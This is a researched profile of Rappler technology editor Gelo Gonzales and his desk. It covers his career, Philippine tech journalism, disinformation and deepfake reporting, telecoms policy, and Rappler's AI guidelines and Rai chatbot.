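# Gelo Gonzales, technology editor at Rappler: career and reporting

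## From magazines to Rappler's technology desk

Gelo Gonzales is a journalist in the Philippines and the technology editor of Rappler, a news website with offices in Pasig, Metro Manila. He joined in 2016, after years of writing about video games, gadgets, cars and basketball for magazines and their websites. He both reports and edits at Rappler.

His title appears on Rappler's undated author page, *About Gelo Gonzales*, and in an early 2024 Rappler newsletter that mentions "our technology editor Gelo Gonzales". No notice of a departure or a successor has surfaced since. He probably still held the post in late 2026, though nothing from those months confirms it.

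Rappler went online in 2012. Maria Ressa, its chief executive, founded it with Glenda Gloria, Chay Hofileña and Beth Frondoso. In its donor appeal, *Power Journalism That Makes a Difference*, the company says its purpose is to merge journalism with technology to strengthen Philippine democracy. Rappler came under attack on social media in 2016, the year Rodrigo Duterte became president. The company then turned to search engines to find its readers, Ressa recalled in *How Rappler Is Building Its Own Communities to Counter AI*, an interview published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). The authorities also revoked Rappler's licence. If the order stood, Mongaya wrote in *Latest posts by Karlo Mikhail Mongaya*, Rappler would be the first news organisation closed by a Philippine government since the Marcos dictatorship. Nieman Reports' *Are You Going to Contribute to the Chaos?*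 reports ten arrest warrants against Ressa and a conviction for cyber libel, but also acquittals for her and the company on five charges of tax fraud. She won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, while cases were still running. By June 2024, eleven simultaneous criminal cases had come down to two, one of which could still shut the site, she said in a conversation published by Poynter (2024).

Gonzales joined Rappler in 2016, the year those attacks began, after working in magazine publishing. According to Rappler, he read a lot of video game magazines when he was young and later wrote for one, his first job in publishing. He then spent seven years as a writer and editor at FHM.com.ph, the website of the Philippine edition of the men's magazine *FHM*, and at Summit Media, the magazine's publisher. He covered cars, basketball, gadgets and video games there. At Rappler he has written about consumer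 devices, online platforms that have changed how people live, and newer ideas that may do the same. Rappler does not date the Summit years or say whether he joined as technology editor or took the post later. The public record also lacks his full name, his education, the name of the game magazine and any awards.

Gonzales does not seem to write his own newsletter. In a January list of its newsletters, Rappler (2026) credits several to named journalists, including Gloria and Hofileña, but none to him, and none of the newsletters is about technology. He may have contributed to *Judgment Call*, which explained to paying members how the newsroom makes its decisions. Rappler (2025) said it came from editors and section heads but did not name them. The newsletter was no longer on the list in January 2026.

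The nearest thing to a public talk by Gonzales is an online discussion he led in January 2024 about a new Samsung phone, which Rappler described as the first to feature artificial intelligence prominently. He was in California to cover the launch. Gian Viterbo of the site Gadget Pilipinas and a content creator who goes by Isa does Tech joined him. The discussion was one of several live sessions on set topics that Rappler used to draw people to Communities, its new mobile app with public chat rooms in which its journalists take part. The audience was probably modest, since each room had about 200 to 300 members at the time.

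### What the technology section covers

Gonzales edits Rappler's technology section, which divides its coverage into eight subjects. One is software and "the issues surrounding" it, which leaves room for policy and harm as well as new features. Another is phones, laptops and televisions, on which Rappler offers what it calls a "pro-consumer take". Hands-on reviews of devices, games, apps and services are a separate subject, as are games and esports. The section also covers startups and older businesses that use technology in new ways, with a preference for Philippine companies, and geek culture, including hobbies and toys. Its social media coverage aims to explain how the platforms change and how those changes affect users. The eighth subject combines long reads, how-to guides and analysis.

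Gonzales had already covered a good part of this before 2016. He had written about games and gadgets in his magazine years, when he very likely also got into the habit of writing for buyers who want to know whether a product is any good. Social media is the obvious addition, and it is a charged subject at Rappler because the site came under attack on the same platforms the technology desk covers.

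Coverage of artificial intelligence appears under the other headings rather than one of its own, for instance in a piece on the data software that supports AI and companies such as the ride-hailing firm Grab.

### The technology beat before Gonzales joined Rappler

The best description of the Philippine technology beat in this period is *Coverage of the Philippine Technology Sector*, an undergraduate thesis that two journalism students at the University of the Philippines Diliman finished in April 2012, four years before Gonzales moved to Rappler. Gomez and Palacios (2012) started from the premise, taken from earlier work, that the beat had "yet to establish secure footing" in the country's journalism.

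The earlier work gave several reasons. Delgado and Ong had found in 2010 that most science stories in the daily broadsheets filled about an eighth of a page, and that the papers rarely followed them up and gave priority to business and politics. A 1995 study of the *Philippine Daily Inquirer* and the *Philippine Star*, which classed computing as science, found more entertainment articles than science and education articles combined. Joey Alarilla, a social media editor at Yahoo! Philippines, had argued that newspapers with shrinking desks and budgets would devote their resources to hard news and sideline niche subjects.

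Most of this evidence is about science reporting. Gomez and Palacios insist elsewhere in the thesis that science and technology are separate beats with different aims, so the studies they cite support their premise only indirectly. They knew of no earlier work that described technology journalism in the Philippines, and they undertook the project to fill that gap.

They filled it with seven interviews in February and March 2012. Three were with journalists: Kathy Moran, who edited the gadgets pages of the *Philippine Star*; Brian Yalung, the online head of the *Manila Bulletin*; and Alex Villafania, a reporter for the website loQal.ph. The other four were with people at technology companies: Nokia, the game publisher PlayWeb, the software firm Misys and Yahoo! Philippines. The students asked Erwin Oliva of Yahoo! the same questions they asked the journalists, because Yahoo! also published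 news and Oliva had covered technology since 1998.

Some of the seven people interviewed knew one another. Gomez and Palacios write that they picked the journalists at random from lists, but in a text message they reprint, they begin by telling Villafania that Oliva had referred them to him. Oliva had also been their teacher. Adonna Tan of PlayWeb said in her interview that Villafania was a friend. These connections don't make the answers false, but such a small, connected group cannot represent a whole profession.

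Their answers contradicted the premise. Villafania denied that editors neglected the beat and said it was growing. Yalung thought it "a little neglected" but guessed, without readership figures, that it was among the three most-read subjects in the news, behind sports and entertainment. Oliva remembered feeling less important than other reporters because technology stories rarely reached the front page, but by 2012 he no longer thought the front page mattered. Tan called the beat strong but said its writers were far less well known than those in sports or lifestyle. She also said Filipinos mostly read about gadgets at the few times of year when a bonus gave them money to spend.

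Gomez and Palacios concluded that the beat was thriving, but this calls for some caution because it comes from people who worked on the beat or wanted coverage from it. Their finding that companies were generally satisfied with the coverage is weaker still. Misys sent nothing to the local press, and its representative was talking about the firm's internal newsletter, so the finding rests only on Nokia and PlayWeb.

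The interviews are more convincing on working conditions, where the journalists had less reason to flatter their own trade. Money was short. Yalung said that the country had plenty of good technology writers but that many wrote for foreign clients, who paid better. According to Oliva, most newspapers' technology pages and many technology magazines had disappeared, and the coverage had moved to the web because a website cost less to run. Gonzales also moved from print to the web, going from a game magazine to a magazine's website and then to a newsroom that began online.

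Nobody in the group had formal training in technology journalism or thought it necessary. Moran had learned by tinkering with gadgets and talking to experts. Yalung had studied information technology and started writing through a blog. Gonzales, who read game magazines as a boy and grew up to write for one, would not have stood out among them.

The beat also depended heavily on the companies it covered. Nokia sent out an average of two press releases a week. Its communications manager, Nikka Abes, was satisfied when reporters kept to the story she had given them, but unhappy when they applied American trends to the Philippines, where the Nokia brand was still strong. Tan had learned at university that editors would rewrite her releases. Once she was working, she found that they changed very little, which she put down to deadlines. Villafania considered it dishonest for a reporter to run a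 release unchanged under a byline.

He gave worse examples, such as reporters who asked for money in return for a good story, reporters and bloggers who never returned expensive devices that companies had lent them for review, and others who brought their families to press events. Yalung saw no harm in accepting a shirt or a free pass, because nobody gets rich that way, but he thought a writer who produced articles for 15,000 pesos a month was "walking on a fine line". Oliva mentioned costly gifts and trips abroad, and said each journalist had to decide alone. Moran had no answer to the question. Seven interviews cannot establish how common any of this was. The students write that keeping review devices was "not uncommon", based on what two people told them.

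The journalists were wary of bloggers. Villafania credited them with part of the beat's growth but would not call them journalists, because they had yet to develop standards of their own. Oliva thought they were too attached to their subject to see it clearly. The distinction between journalists and bloggers had become less strict by 2024, at least at Rappler, where Gonzales shared his session on the Samsung phone with a content creator.

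The technology beat was older than talk of its insecure footing suggests. By 2012, Moran had been writing about gadgets for about fifteen years. By November 2026, enough colleagues had died for the technology news site Newsbytes.PH to mark All Souls' Day with a tribute to them, *IN MEMORIAM* (2026).

The interviewees disagreed about the subject itself. Moran said that technology could be "a very cold beat" because it was so often about equipment and so rarely about people. She saw the job as making devices interesting and understandable to an ordinary reader. Oliva thought that technology writers lived in their own world and wrote for one another, and that a story had to answer "so what?" by connecting a technology to the people who used it, or to politics. In his view there was no longer really a technology beat, because technology had spread into everything that other reporters covered.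 Rappler kept the beat and gave it an editor, but its list of subjects includes both Moran's devices and reviews and the social platforms and "issues" that Oliva had in mind.

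## Articles on platforms, AI and Philippine technology policy

Two articles are certainly by Gonzales. He wrote *Stars, influencers get paid to boost Duterte propaganda, fake news* (February 2021) with Camille Elemia, a Rappler reporter who covered media and disinformation, and *FAST FACTS: The media industry's struggles amid CNN Philippines' closure* (January 2024) alone. He has presumably written many more since 2016, but no article from 2025 or 2026 can be firmly attributed to him.

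Both articles ran outside the section Gonzales edits, in Newsbreak, Rappler's section for investigations and background pieces. Neither is mainly about AI or a Philippine technology law. The available examples on those subjects are Rappler articles by other people or unidentified authors.

### Celebrities paid to spread propaganda

Elemia and Gonzales asked how celebrities had come to spread political falsehoods on Facebook, and what they earned from it. Their main evidence was a set of internal documents from Twinmark Media Enterprises, a digital marketing group. The documents, which Rappler obtained and verified, recorded what the group paid several celebrities and influencers for 2017 and 2018, the last two years before its ban from Facebook. The sums ran from six figures into the millions of pesos. A million pesos was then roughly $20,000, or about four and a half years' pay at the 2022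 median wage for full-time workers.

In return, the celebrities shared posts and links from questionable websites, some of which carried government propaganda and false stories. Their fame made obscure sites look respectable and helped the sites' network grow. Elemia and Gonzales found that, despite Facebook's ban, Twinmark was still operating on the platform in 2021 and some stars were still promoting its material.

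They acknowledged that some of the stars had helped only indirectly. Payment records are good evidence of who was paid and how much, but much weaker evidence of what a celebrity knew about the site behind a link. A marketing company's payments to celebrities also can't show, on their own, whether anyone in government was paying the company.

Gonzales's share of the investigation is unclear. Elemia's name comes first in the byline, and disinformation was her beat. When Rappler discussed the findings on its podcast *Beyond the Stories*, the speakers were Elemia, entertainment editor Bea Cupin, and researcher and writer Jodesz Gavilan.

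Later research suggests that the trade grew. In August 2023 Gaby Baizas reported in Rappler's technology section on a study that put spending on online political influencers for the 2022 elections at up to 1.5 billion pesos, or about $27 million. Fatima Gaw and five other Filipino academics wrote the study, and Internews, a nonprofit that supports independent media, sponsored it. They looked at organised manipulation of public opinion in general, not only false stories. They found that campaigns had moved from the "classic fake news playbook" towards subtler techniques, the *Philippine Daily Inquirer* reported in *A P1.5-B industry*. That makes the problem harder to police than it looked in 2021, because a fact-checker can refute a false story but can do little about a paid endorsement that contains no false claim.

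The technology section returned to the subject in an explainer by another writer, Ailla Dela Cruz. *How Maggie Wilson's disinformation battle helped expose paid propagandists* described how the celebrity's fight against paid online attacks had exposed a campaign that funded influencers.

By 2025, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had fallen out with Vice President Sara Duterte. In March, police arrested her father, former president Rodrigo Duterte, on a warrant from the International Criminal Court. *Philippines*, a 2025 report on internet freedom by the US organisation Freedom House, describes networks of accounts on both sides of the feud. One defended Marcos and attacked the vice president early in the year, and others rallied to Rodrigo Duterte after his arrest. Congress summoned pro-Duterte bloggers and influencers to hearings, and the authorities investigated or arrested some of them over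 alleged falsehoods. Several also seemed to have lost their Facebook accounts. Four years earlier, Elemia and Gonzales had written about influencers who helped the government of the day. By 2025, influencers on the same political side were under pressure from a government they opposed, which makes it harder to tell whether the authorities were targeting disinformation or silencing critics.

The government was still negotiating with Meta, Facebook's owner, in 2026. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT, Meta agree to form working group on harmful content, online threats* (2026) covers an August meeting between Meta and the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT), held after complaints that the company was not cooperating. The two agreed to set up a technical group to respond faster to harmful content, threats of violence and child sexual abuse material. Paid political posts might count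 as harmful content, but the agreement does not seem to be aimed at them.

### The closure of CNN Philippines

Gonzales published his second article on January 29, 2024, the day the news channel CNN Philippines officially shut down. He set out to explain what the closure showed about the news business. The site Media Newser Philippines had already reported the closure on January 25 from anonymous sources, according to *Shrinking news space* by the Center for Media Freedom and Responsibility (CMFR), a Philippine press freedom group.

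He reported that the channel had lost more than five billion pesos, or about $90 million, since it began operating in 2015, and that about 300 employees were affected. He also cited job cuts that month at the *Los Angeles Times*, *Time* and *Business Insider*.

Gonzales states his own opinion most clearly in this article. He called the closure "a grim reminder of the current state of the media industry" and wrote that older media companies had spent years looking for a way to support themselves in the internet age, with little or no success.

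The figures for CNN Philippines don't fit that view as well as they first appear to. A loss of five billion pesos over nine years averages about 550 million a year, but CMFR cites reports, including one by Rappler, that put the 2022 loss at 239.7 million, less than half the average. Either the early years were far worse or the two figures count different things. The channel lost money to the end, but its losses may have been shrinking.

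Gonzales also thought the future of ANC, another news channel, was in doubt because the cable company Sky Cable was due to sign off on February 26. In February, however, Rappler reported in its technology section that a deal between Sky Cable and the telecoms company PLDT had failed, and that Sky Cable was now working with the broadband provider Converge to improve its network. ANC's troubles were political as well as commercial, because its owner, ABS-CBN, had to stop broadcasting in 2020 after Congress refused to renew its franchise.

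The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism reports that NewsWatch Plus, a service on the channel RPTV, has filled the gap left by CNN Philippines with a schedule that draws partly on archived material. That is probably a cheaper way to run a news channel, and it hardly refutes Gonzales's pessimism.

### AI and the software beneath it

Rappler's 2024 article *A look at the 'data plumbing' that powers AI* is the best example of the desk's work on the AI business. It covers the software that prepares data for AI at companies such as Grab, the payments company Maya and the cryptocurrency platform Coins.ph. Its author is not known, so it cannot be taken as Gonzales's opinion.

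"Plumbing" is a fair name for the work of preparing a company's data for AI. A company like Grab keeps its records of trips, payments and complaints in separate systems. Before an AI model can use them, engineers have to combine the records, remove errors and duplicates, and decide who may see what. Databricks, an American company, sells software for this work, and the article features one of its vice presidents, Cecily Ng, who called the Philippines an "especially exciting market" for AI. Because she sells to that market, her enthusiasm is better evidence of Databricks's plans than of how much Philippine companies were benefiting from AI.

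Two years later, the debate had shifted from software to buildings and electricity. In *Philippines AI Buildout Timeline*, Matt Gonzales (2026) described a $34.4 billion plan to give the country 1.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2033. Two large American cloud companies were looking at sites. Matt Gonzales writes for the American site TechRepublic and is a different journalist from Gelo Gonzales.

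The head of the Analytics and AI Association of the Philippines was not convinced, and argued in August 2026 that the country should first find out how much demand there was (Newsbytes.PH, *AI group*, 2026). Ng's optimism does not settle that question. A good market for Databricks need not mean a good market for local data centres, because a company in Manila can buy data software and run it on rented computers abroad.

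The technology section has also covered AI as a public issue. In March 2024, it reported on PhilDec 2.0, a discussion of digital rights and democracy at which experts advocated using AI and teaching people about it. Gonzales's own views on AI, or on how governments should regulate it, are not clear from his known work.

### Telecoms law and internet access

No article by Gonzales on Philippine telecoms law was found, and the way Rappler divides its coverage may be part of the reason. Its business section published Aika Rey's 2021 report on the launch of the phone company Dito, Michelle Abad's December 2022 article on SIM card registration, and Vixey Lama's 2023 report on poor service at PLDT.

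Abad reported that the National Privacy Commission had ordered phone companies to fix privacy problems in their registration systems. A law passed that October required everyone with a SIM card to give their phone company personal details and photo identification, or lose service. Some companies had used the process to ask permission to use the data in marketing. By July 2023 people had registered more than 113 million cards. Critics had warned that the law would put privacy at risk and do little to stop spam and fraud. That September, a ransomware attack on a separate database, the state health insurer's, compromised the records of more than 13 million members and made the danger of keeping so much personal data easier to see.

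Three years after the law passed, the technology desk's November 2025 review of the year in Philippine technology still covered scams, along with ChatGPT use and internet access. The review's author is not known either. Continued scams are consistent with the critics' warning, but they cannot show how much fraud there would have been without registration.

The main event in internet access in 2025 was the Konektadong Pinoy ("Connected Filipino") Act, which became law in August. Until then, a new telecoms company needed a franchise from both houses of Congress and then certification from the regulator, the National Telecommunications Commission. The delay benefited companies already in the market. PLDT and its rival Globe had most of the country's subscribers, and after they jointly bought a third company's telecoms assets in 2016, they controlled about 80 percent of the country's mobile frequencies.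 The House of Representatives had passed an earlier version of the act in 2021, but it stalled in the Senate.

The new law removes the need for a congressional franchise. As Freedom House explains, it also simplifies licensing and makes it easier for satellite internet companies to enter the market. A licence does not give a newcomer towers or frequencies, so the law's effect on competition will also depend on how the regulator allocates frequencies.

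Price is a large part of the problem. The comparison site Cable put the average broadband package at about 2,050 pesos a month in 2023, roughly 11 percent of a full-time worker's median monthly wage in 2022. In June 2023 the DICT said that 65 percent of the country lacked easy access to the internet. Freedom House raised its rating for the country's internet infrastructure in 2025 because mobile connections were faster and more people were online, but left its rating for affordability and equal access at one point out of three. Its assessment covered a period before the Konektadong Pinoy Act passed, so those scores do not reflect the law's effects.

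## The technology desk in Rappler's work on disinformation and AI

Gonzales edits the technology section, which publishes some of Rappler's writing on disinformation and AI, but other people lead the work behind it. Gemma Mendoza leads Rappler's work on disinformation, which combines data research, fact-checking and community workshops, according to Rappler's *About Gemma B. Mendoza*. She joined Newsbreak, then a magazine, as a researcher and writer in 2001, managed its move from print to the web, and later ran ABS-CBN's news website.

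Don Kevin Hapal is Rappler's head of data and innovation. His team of analysts also works on marketing campaigns and audience strategy for Rappler and its partners. Rappler's *About Don Kevin Hapal* credits one of his investigations with leading to one of Facebook's biggest takedowns, which removed 220 Facebook pages, 73 Facebook accounts and 29 Instagram accounts with a combined 43 million followers. This was very likely the January 2019 ban on Twinmark, the company Elemia and Gonzales wrote about two years later. If so, Hapal investigated the subject before they wrote about it. The claim that his article prompted the takedown comes from his employer, and Facebook may have had its own reasons for acting when it did.

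### The March 2025 analysis of posts defending Duterte

Three days after Rodrigo Duterte's arrest on March 11, 2025, the technology section published *How online supporters made a victim of Duterte after ICC arrest*, by Gaby Baizas and Pauline Macaraeg. Gonzales may have handled the article as the section's editor, but Baizas and Macaraeg did the reporting. They worked with The Nerve, a data forensics company, to trace how Duterte's supporters used Facebook, what stories they told and how those stories affected public opinion.

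The supporters had built their following by coordinating shares with entertainment communities and fan pages, according to CMFR's *Journalists expose disinformation machinery on Duterte’s ICC arrest*. This presumably put political posts in front of people who had joined to read about celebrities. The same network labelled Duterte's critics communists or *dilawan* ("yellows"), an insult for the liberal opposition.

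Coordination is hard to prove from posts alone, because sincere supporters who copy one another can look much like a paid network. Cristina Chi of Philstar.com had stronger evidence. She found that about 200 Facebook accounts and pages had posted identical messages within 12 hours, all accusing the police of abducting Duterte. The claim was online in the same words hours before his family and lawyers called the arrest a kidnapping. Somebody had probably prepared the text, though the timing doesn't show who.

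The Nerve later found that pro-Duterte networks had also bought advertisements for between under 100 pesos and 8,999 pesos (about $160), with an estimated audience of at least one million. Rappler's *Engineered lies* (2025) gives those figures and also describes a network of real people who believed the falsehoods they spread. Paid promotion and sincere belief can coexist, and the Influence Industry Project's *Influence Campaigns in the Philippines* calls pro-Duterte influence "a cyborg that is part machinery, part organic support".

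### The review of disinformation in 2023

The technology section's broadest treatment of AI and disinformation is *Disinformation in 2023*, an end-of-year review (Rappler, 2023). Its author is unknown, so it should not be credited to Gonzales, although he would have been an obvious person to write it.

The writer concluded that the flood of convincing fakes many people had expected from cheap image and video generators in 2023 "didn't happen this year". This conclusion relied mainly on Freedom House's annual report on internet freedom, which found that people still did much of the work of spreading disinformation. Governments in 47 countries used commentators to push their line, mostly through private firms so that they could deny involvement. AI tools had helped to distort political or social information in 16 countries. These figures are decent evidence that the older methods were more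 widespread, but they are counts of countries rather than posts or viewers, so they are little guide to the volume of AI material.

The little AI propaganda there was looked crude. Venezuelan state media used Synthesia, a $30-a-month online tool, to create American-looking newsreaders who said reports of hyperinflation and food shortages were overblown. A campaign in favour of the Chinese Communist Party used the same tool to make presenters for a nonexistent channel, Wolf News.

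The writer nevertheless expected propagandists to rely on AI more and more, as did Freedom House. The tools were cheap and easy to use, and the networks needed to spread their output already existed. A convincing fake is of little use without an audience, so people who already had troll accounts and paid influencers stood to gain the most.

The review's main Philippine examples did not depend on AI. One was the campaign against the celebrity Maggie Wilson, which Dela Cruz also covered. Wilson showed that a group of TikTok creators had used the same script, hashtags and screenshots to attack her and her company, Acasa Manila. They had received about 8,000 pesos (roughly $145) to post the material. Others then noticed that some of the same creators had promoted President Marcos's programmes with similar scripts. That suggests a pool of creators for hire, but it is not evidence that his government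 was involved in the attack on Wilson.

The other example, the story of the Marcos family's supposed gold, was older. Rappler fact-checked 130 claims about the family in President Marcos's first year in office, and 48 were about the gold and the bank accounts said to hold it. Fact-checkers choose what to check, so the total does not measure how common such claims were. But the story was still circulating that year, even though fact-checkers had debunked it before it helped Marcos win in 2022.

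The writer argued that AI companies were releasing products quickly while regulation lagged behind, as social media companies had done. The review quoted Christopher Wylie, who exposed the data firm Cambridge Analytica, as saying that a toaster has to meet more safety requirements than an AI system. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, was still a proposal then, and lobbyists were trying to weaken its rules for the most powerful models. Western governments also favoured labels on AI-generated content.

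The toaster comparison is limited because a toaster that catches fire has failed, whereas a voice generator that convincingly fakes a president is working as designed, and the harm depends on who uses it. Labels would not have helped with the Philippine examples either, since people had written the TikTok scripts and spread the gold story without needing AI. The case for safeguards therefore depended heavily on the forecast.

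### How the forecast held up

The May 2025 midterm election was the first national vote in the Philippines after the review. In *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race*, Gonzales and Chua (2025) counted the altered material that partners in Tsek.ph, a fact-checking coalition, identified during the campaign. This Gonzales is Pipo Gonzales, a journalism lecturer at the University of the Philippines Diliman, not Gelo Gonzales. Between February 11 and May 10, the partners found 35 separate altered claims. Eleven were probably deepfakes, made with AI to impersonate someone or distort events. The other 24 were cheapfakes, made by simpler means such as cutting a video, doctoring a picture or laying a false voice-over on real footage.

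One deepfake used an image that First Lady Liza Araneta-Marcos had posted from Rome to show her dancing in a campaign video for Duterte's Senate candidates. Another made Vice President Sara Duterte appear to give a speech in Mandarin. Ten of the eleven deepfakes had manipulated sound and nine had manipulated video. To make cheapfakes, somebody recut a clip of the television host Vice Ganda endorsing one Senate candidate, Benhur Abalos, into endorsements of twelve others.

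The forecast was right about the direction, but the old methods were still about twice as common. The sample is small, and the partners could only count the fakes they noticed. A good deepfake is harder to spot than a doctored screenshot, so the real gap may have been narrower. The count also leaves out false claims that involved no altered media.

AI looks even less important in Rappler's own figures for all of 2025. Deepfakes accounted for 6.61 percent of its 545 fact-checks, or about 36, and they typically advertised miracle cures rather than candidates. The Duterte family was the subject of 155 of the fact-checks, more than four times the number that involved deepfakes. Rappler's results are compatible with Tsek.ph's because Tsek.ph's figure is a share of altered material only, while Rappler's is a share of everything it checked.

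Neither count includes every use of AI. In June 2025, allies of Sara Duterte shared a video in which two AI-generated schoolboys, not modelled on real people, criticised her impeachment. Senator Ronald dela Rosa defended sharing it, saying "Even if it's AI…I agree with the point", Fortune reported. In another viral video, an AI-generated old woman argued the other side. Invented people like these can make an opinion look more popular than it is without making a checkable claim. AI-generated text is even harder to trace. Freedom House cites a report that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had acted that month against accounts using the chatbot in influence operations that favoured Marcos. Here an existing political operation adopted a new tool, which is close to what the review had predicted.

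Later reporting undercut another of the writer's judgements in the review, that pro-China propaganda in the Philippines had grown weaker online by late 2023 and that its promoters were turning to news panels and public events. Two years later, Rappler obtained internal documents from a 3.7-million-peso (roughly $65,000) operation that ran a large network of fake accounts. The accounts posed as teachers, government employees and construction workers and spread pro-Beijing messages, according to *Rewriting reality* (2025), a round-up by the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism.

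The evidence from 2026 is thinner, with no count comparable to Tsek.ph's, but Silvestre (2026), in *AI-driven disinformation raises concerns amid PH’s growing digital economy*, described a growing use of AI in propaganda campaigns. The tactics that researchers described in detail were mostly familiar. In March, The Nerve's *3 playbook tactics that persist a year after Duterte’s arrest* (2026) examined posts from the days after Duterte's pre-trial hearings in The Hague. His supporters used the killing of a girl in Cebu to defend his drug war, although nobody had confirmed that the suspect used drugs. They blamed human rights advocates for protecting drug users. They also attacked the families of people killed in the drug war, in one case with a photograph altered, possibly with AI, to show relatives holding designer bags, though this method would have worked without AI.

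By then the argument over safeguards had reached Congress. In May the National Bureau of Investigation asked for a law against troll farms, fake accounts and deceptive AI content (Escosio, 2026, *NBI seeks law vs troll farms, AI deepfakes*). By September the House of Representatives had approved the Digital Media Anti-False Information Act, which would make it a crime to deliberately create and spread false information. In an Inter Press Service interview, *Responding to Disinformation Can’t Mean Giving the Government a Mandate to Police* (2026), Josalee Deinla of the National Union of Peoples' Lawyers objected that the act would let the government police truth.

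In the 2023 review, the writer asked for rules on the companies that make AI tools, while the bill targets the people who post. Philippine prosecutors can also use laws on online speech against journalists, as Ressa's conviction for cyber libel shows.

### Rappler's AI guidelines and its chatbot

In 2023 Rappler also published guidelines for its own use of AI, which it describes as the first from a Philippine newsroom. There is no known record of Gonzales helping to write them or to develop Rai, the company's chatbot. When Rappler won an international competition for newsroom AI projects that November, it named Hapal, Gilian Uy and Matthew Yuching as its representatives.

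Under Rappler's guidelines, a team from several units vets proposals for AI tools. Rappler does not name the team's members, so Gonzales could be one of them. A group of employees must then test each tool, and senior management must approve it, before the whole company can use it. Staff may use generative AI to summarise, transcribe, translate, sort data and check grammar, but not as a substitute for newsgathering. Rappler promises to label AI-generated content and to have a person review it before publication.

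Before Rai became a news chatbot, it moderated online discussions about how to govern AI. Rappler launched it for that purpose in September 2023, in partnership with OpenAI. Rai asked participants questions, followed up on their answers and drafted policy ideas. The first 15 consultations, some of which also used human moderators, produced 95 ideas, but Rappler reported that more participants found the human-led discussions engaging and trustworthy. Transcription errors sometimes changed the meaning of what non-native English speakers had said. Hapal later said in DW Akademie's *Advancing dialogue with the help of AI* that Rappler's talks with OpenAI had led to nothing concrete, though Rappler had found paying customers for AI-run market research.

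The current version of Rai, which launched on the Communities app in October 2024, answers readers' questions from more than 400,000 Rappler and Newsbreak stories and from vetted data such as election results. The software first searches that archive for relevant passages, using a database of connections between people, places and events. It then gives the passages to a language model, which writes the answer. This reduces the risk of invented facts, but the model can still misread a passage or combine two passages wrongly.

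Rai also fits awkwardly with the guidelines because nobody can review its answers before readers see them, as an editor can with AI summaries. Rappler relies instead on technical limits, on Rai's ability to respond that it has no answer, and on its usual corrections policy once someone reports a mistake.

Rai has also given some outdated answers. Rappler tells users that the chatbot takes in new articles every 15 minutes, but a fault kept the latest stories out for several weeks in July 2025, according to GIJN's *How Newsrooms Are Using AI Chatbots to Leverage Their Own Reporting*. In the same article, Mendoza said reporters used Rai to catch up on subjects they did not normally follow, such as the long hearings on Sara Duterte's confidential funds. A reporter who did that in July could have missed the newest developments without realising it.
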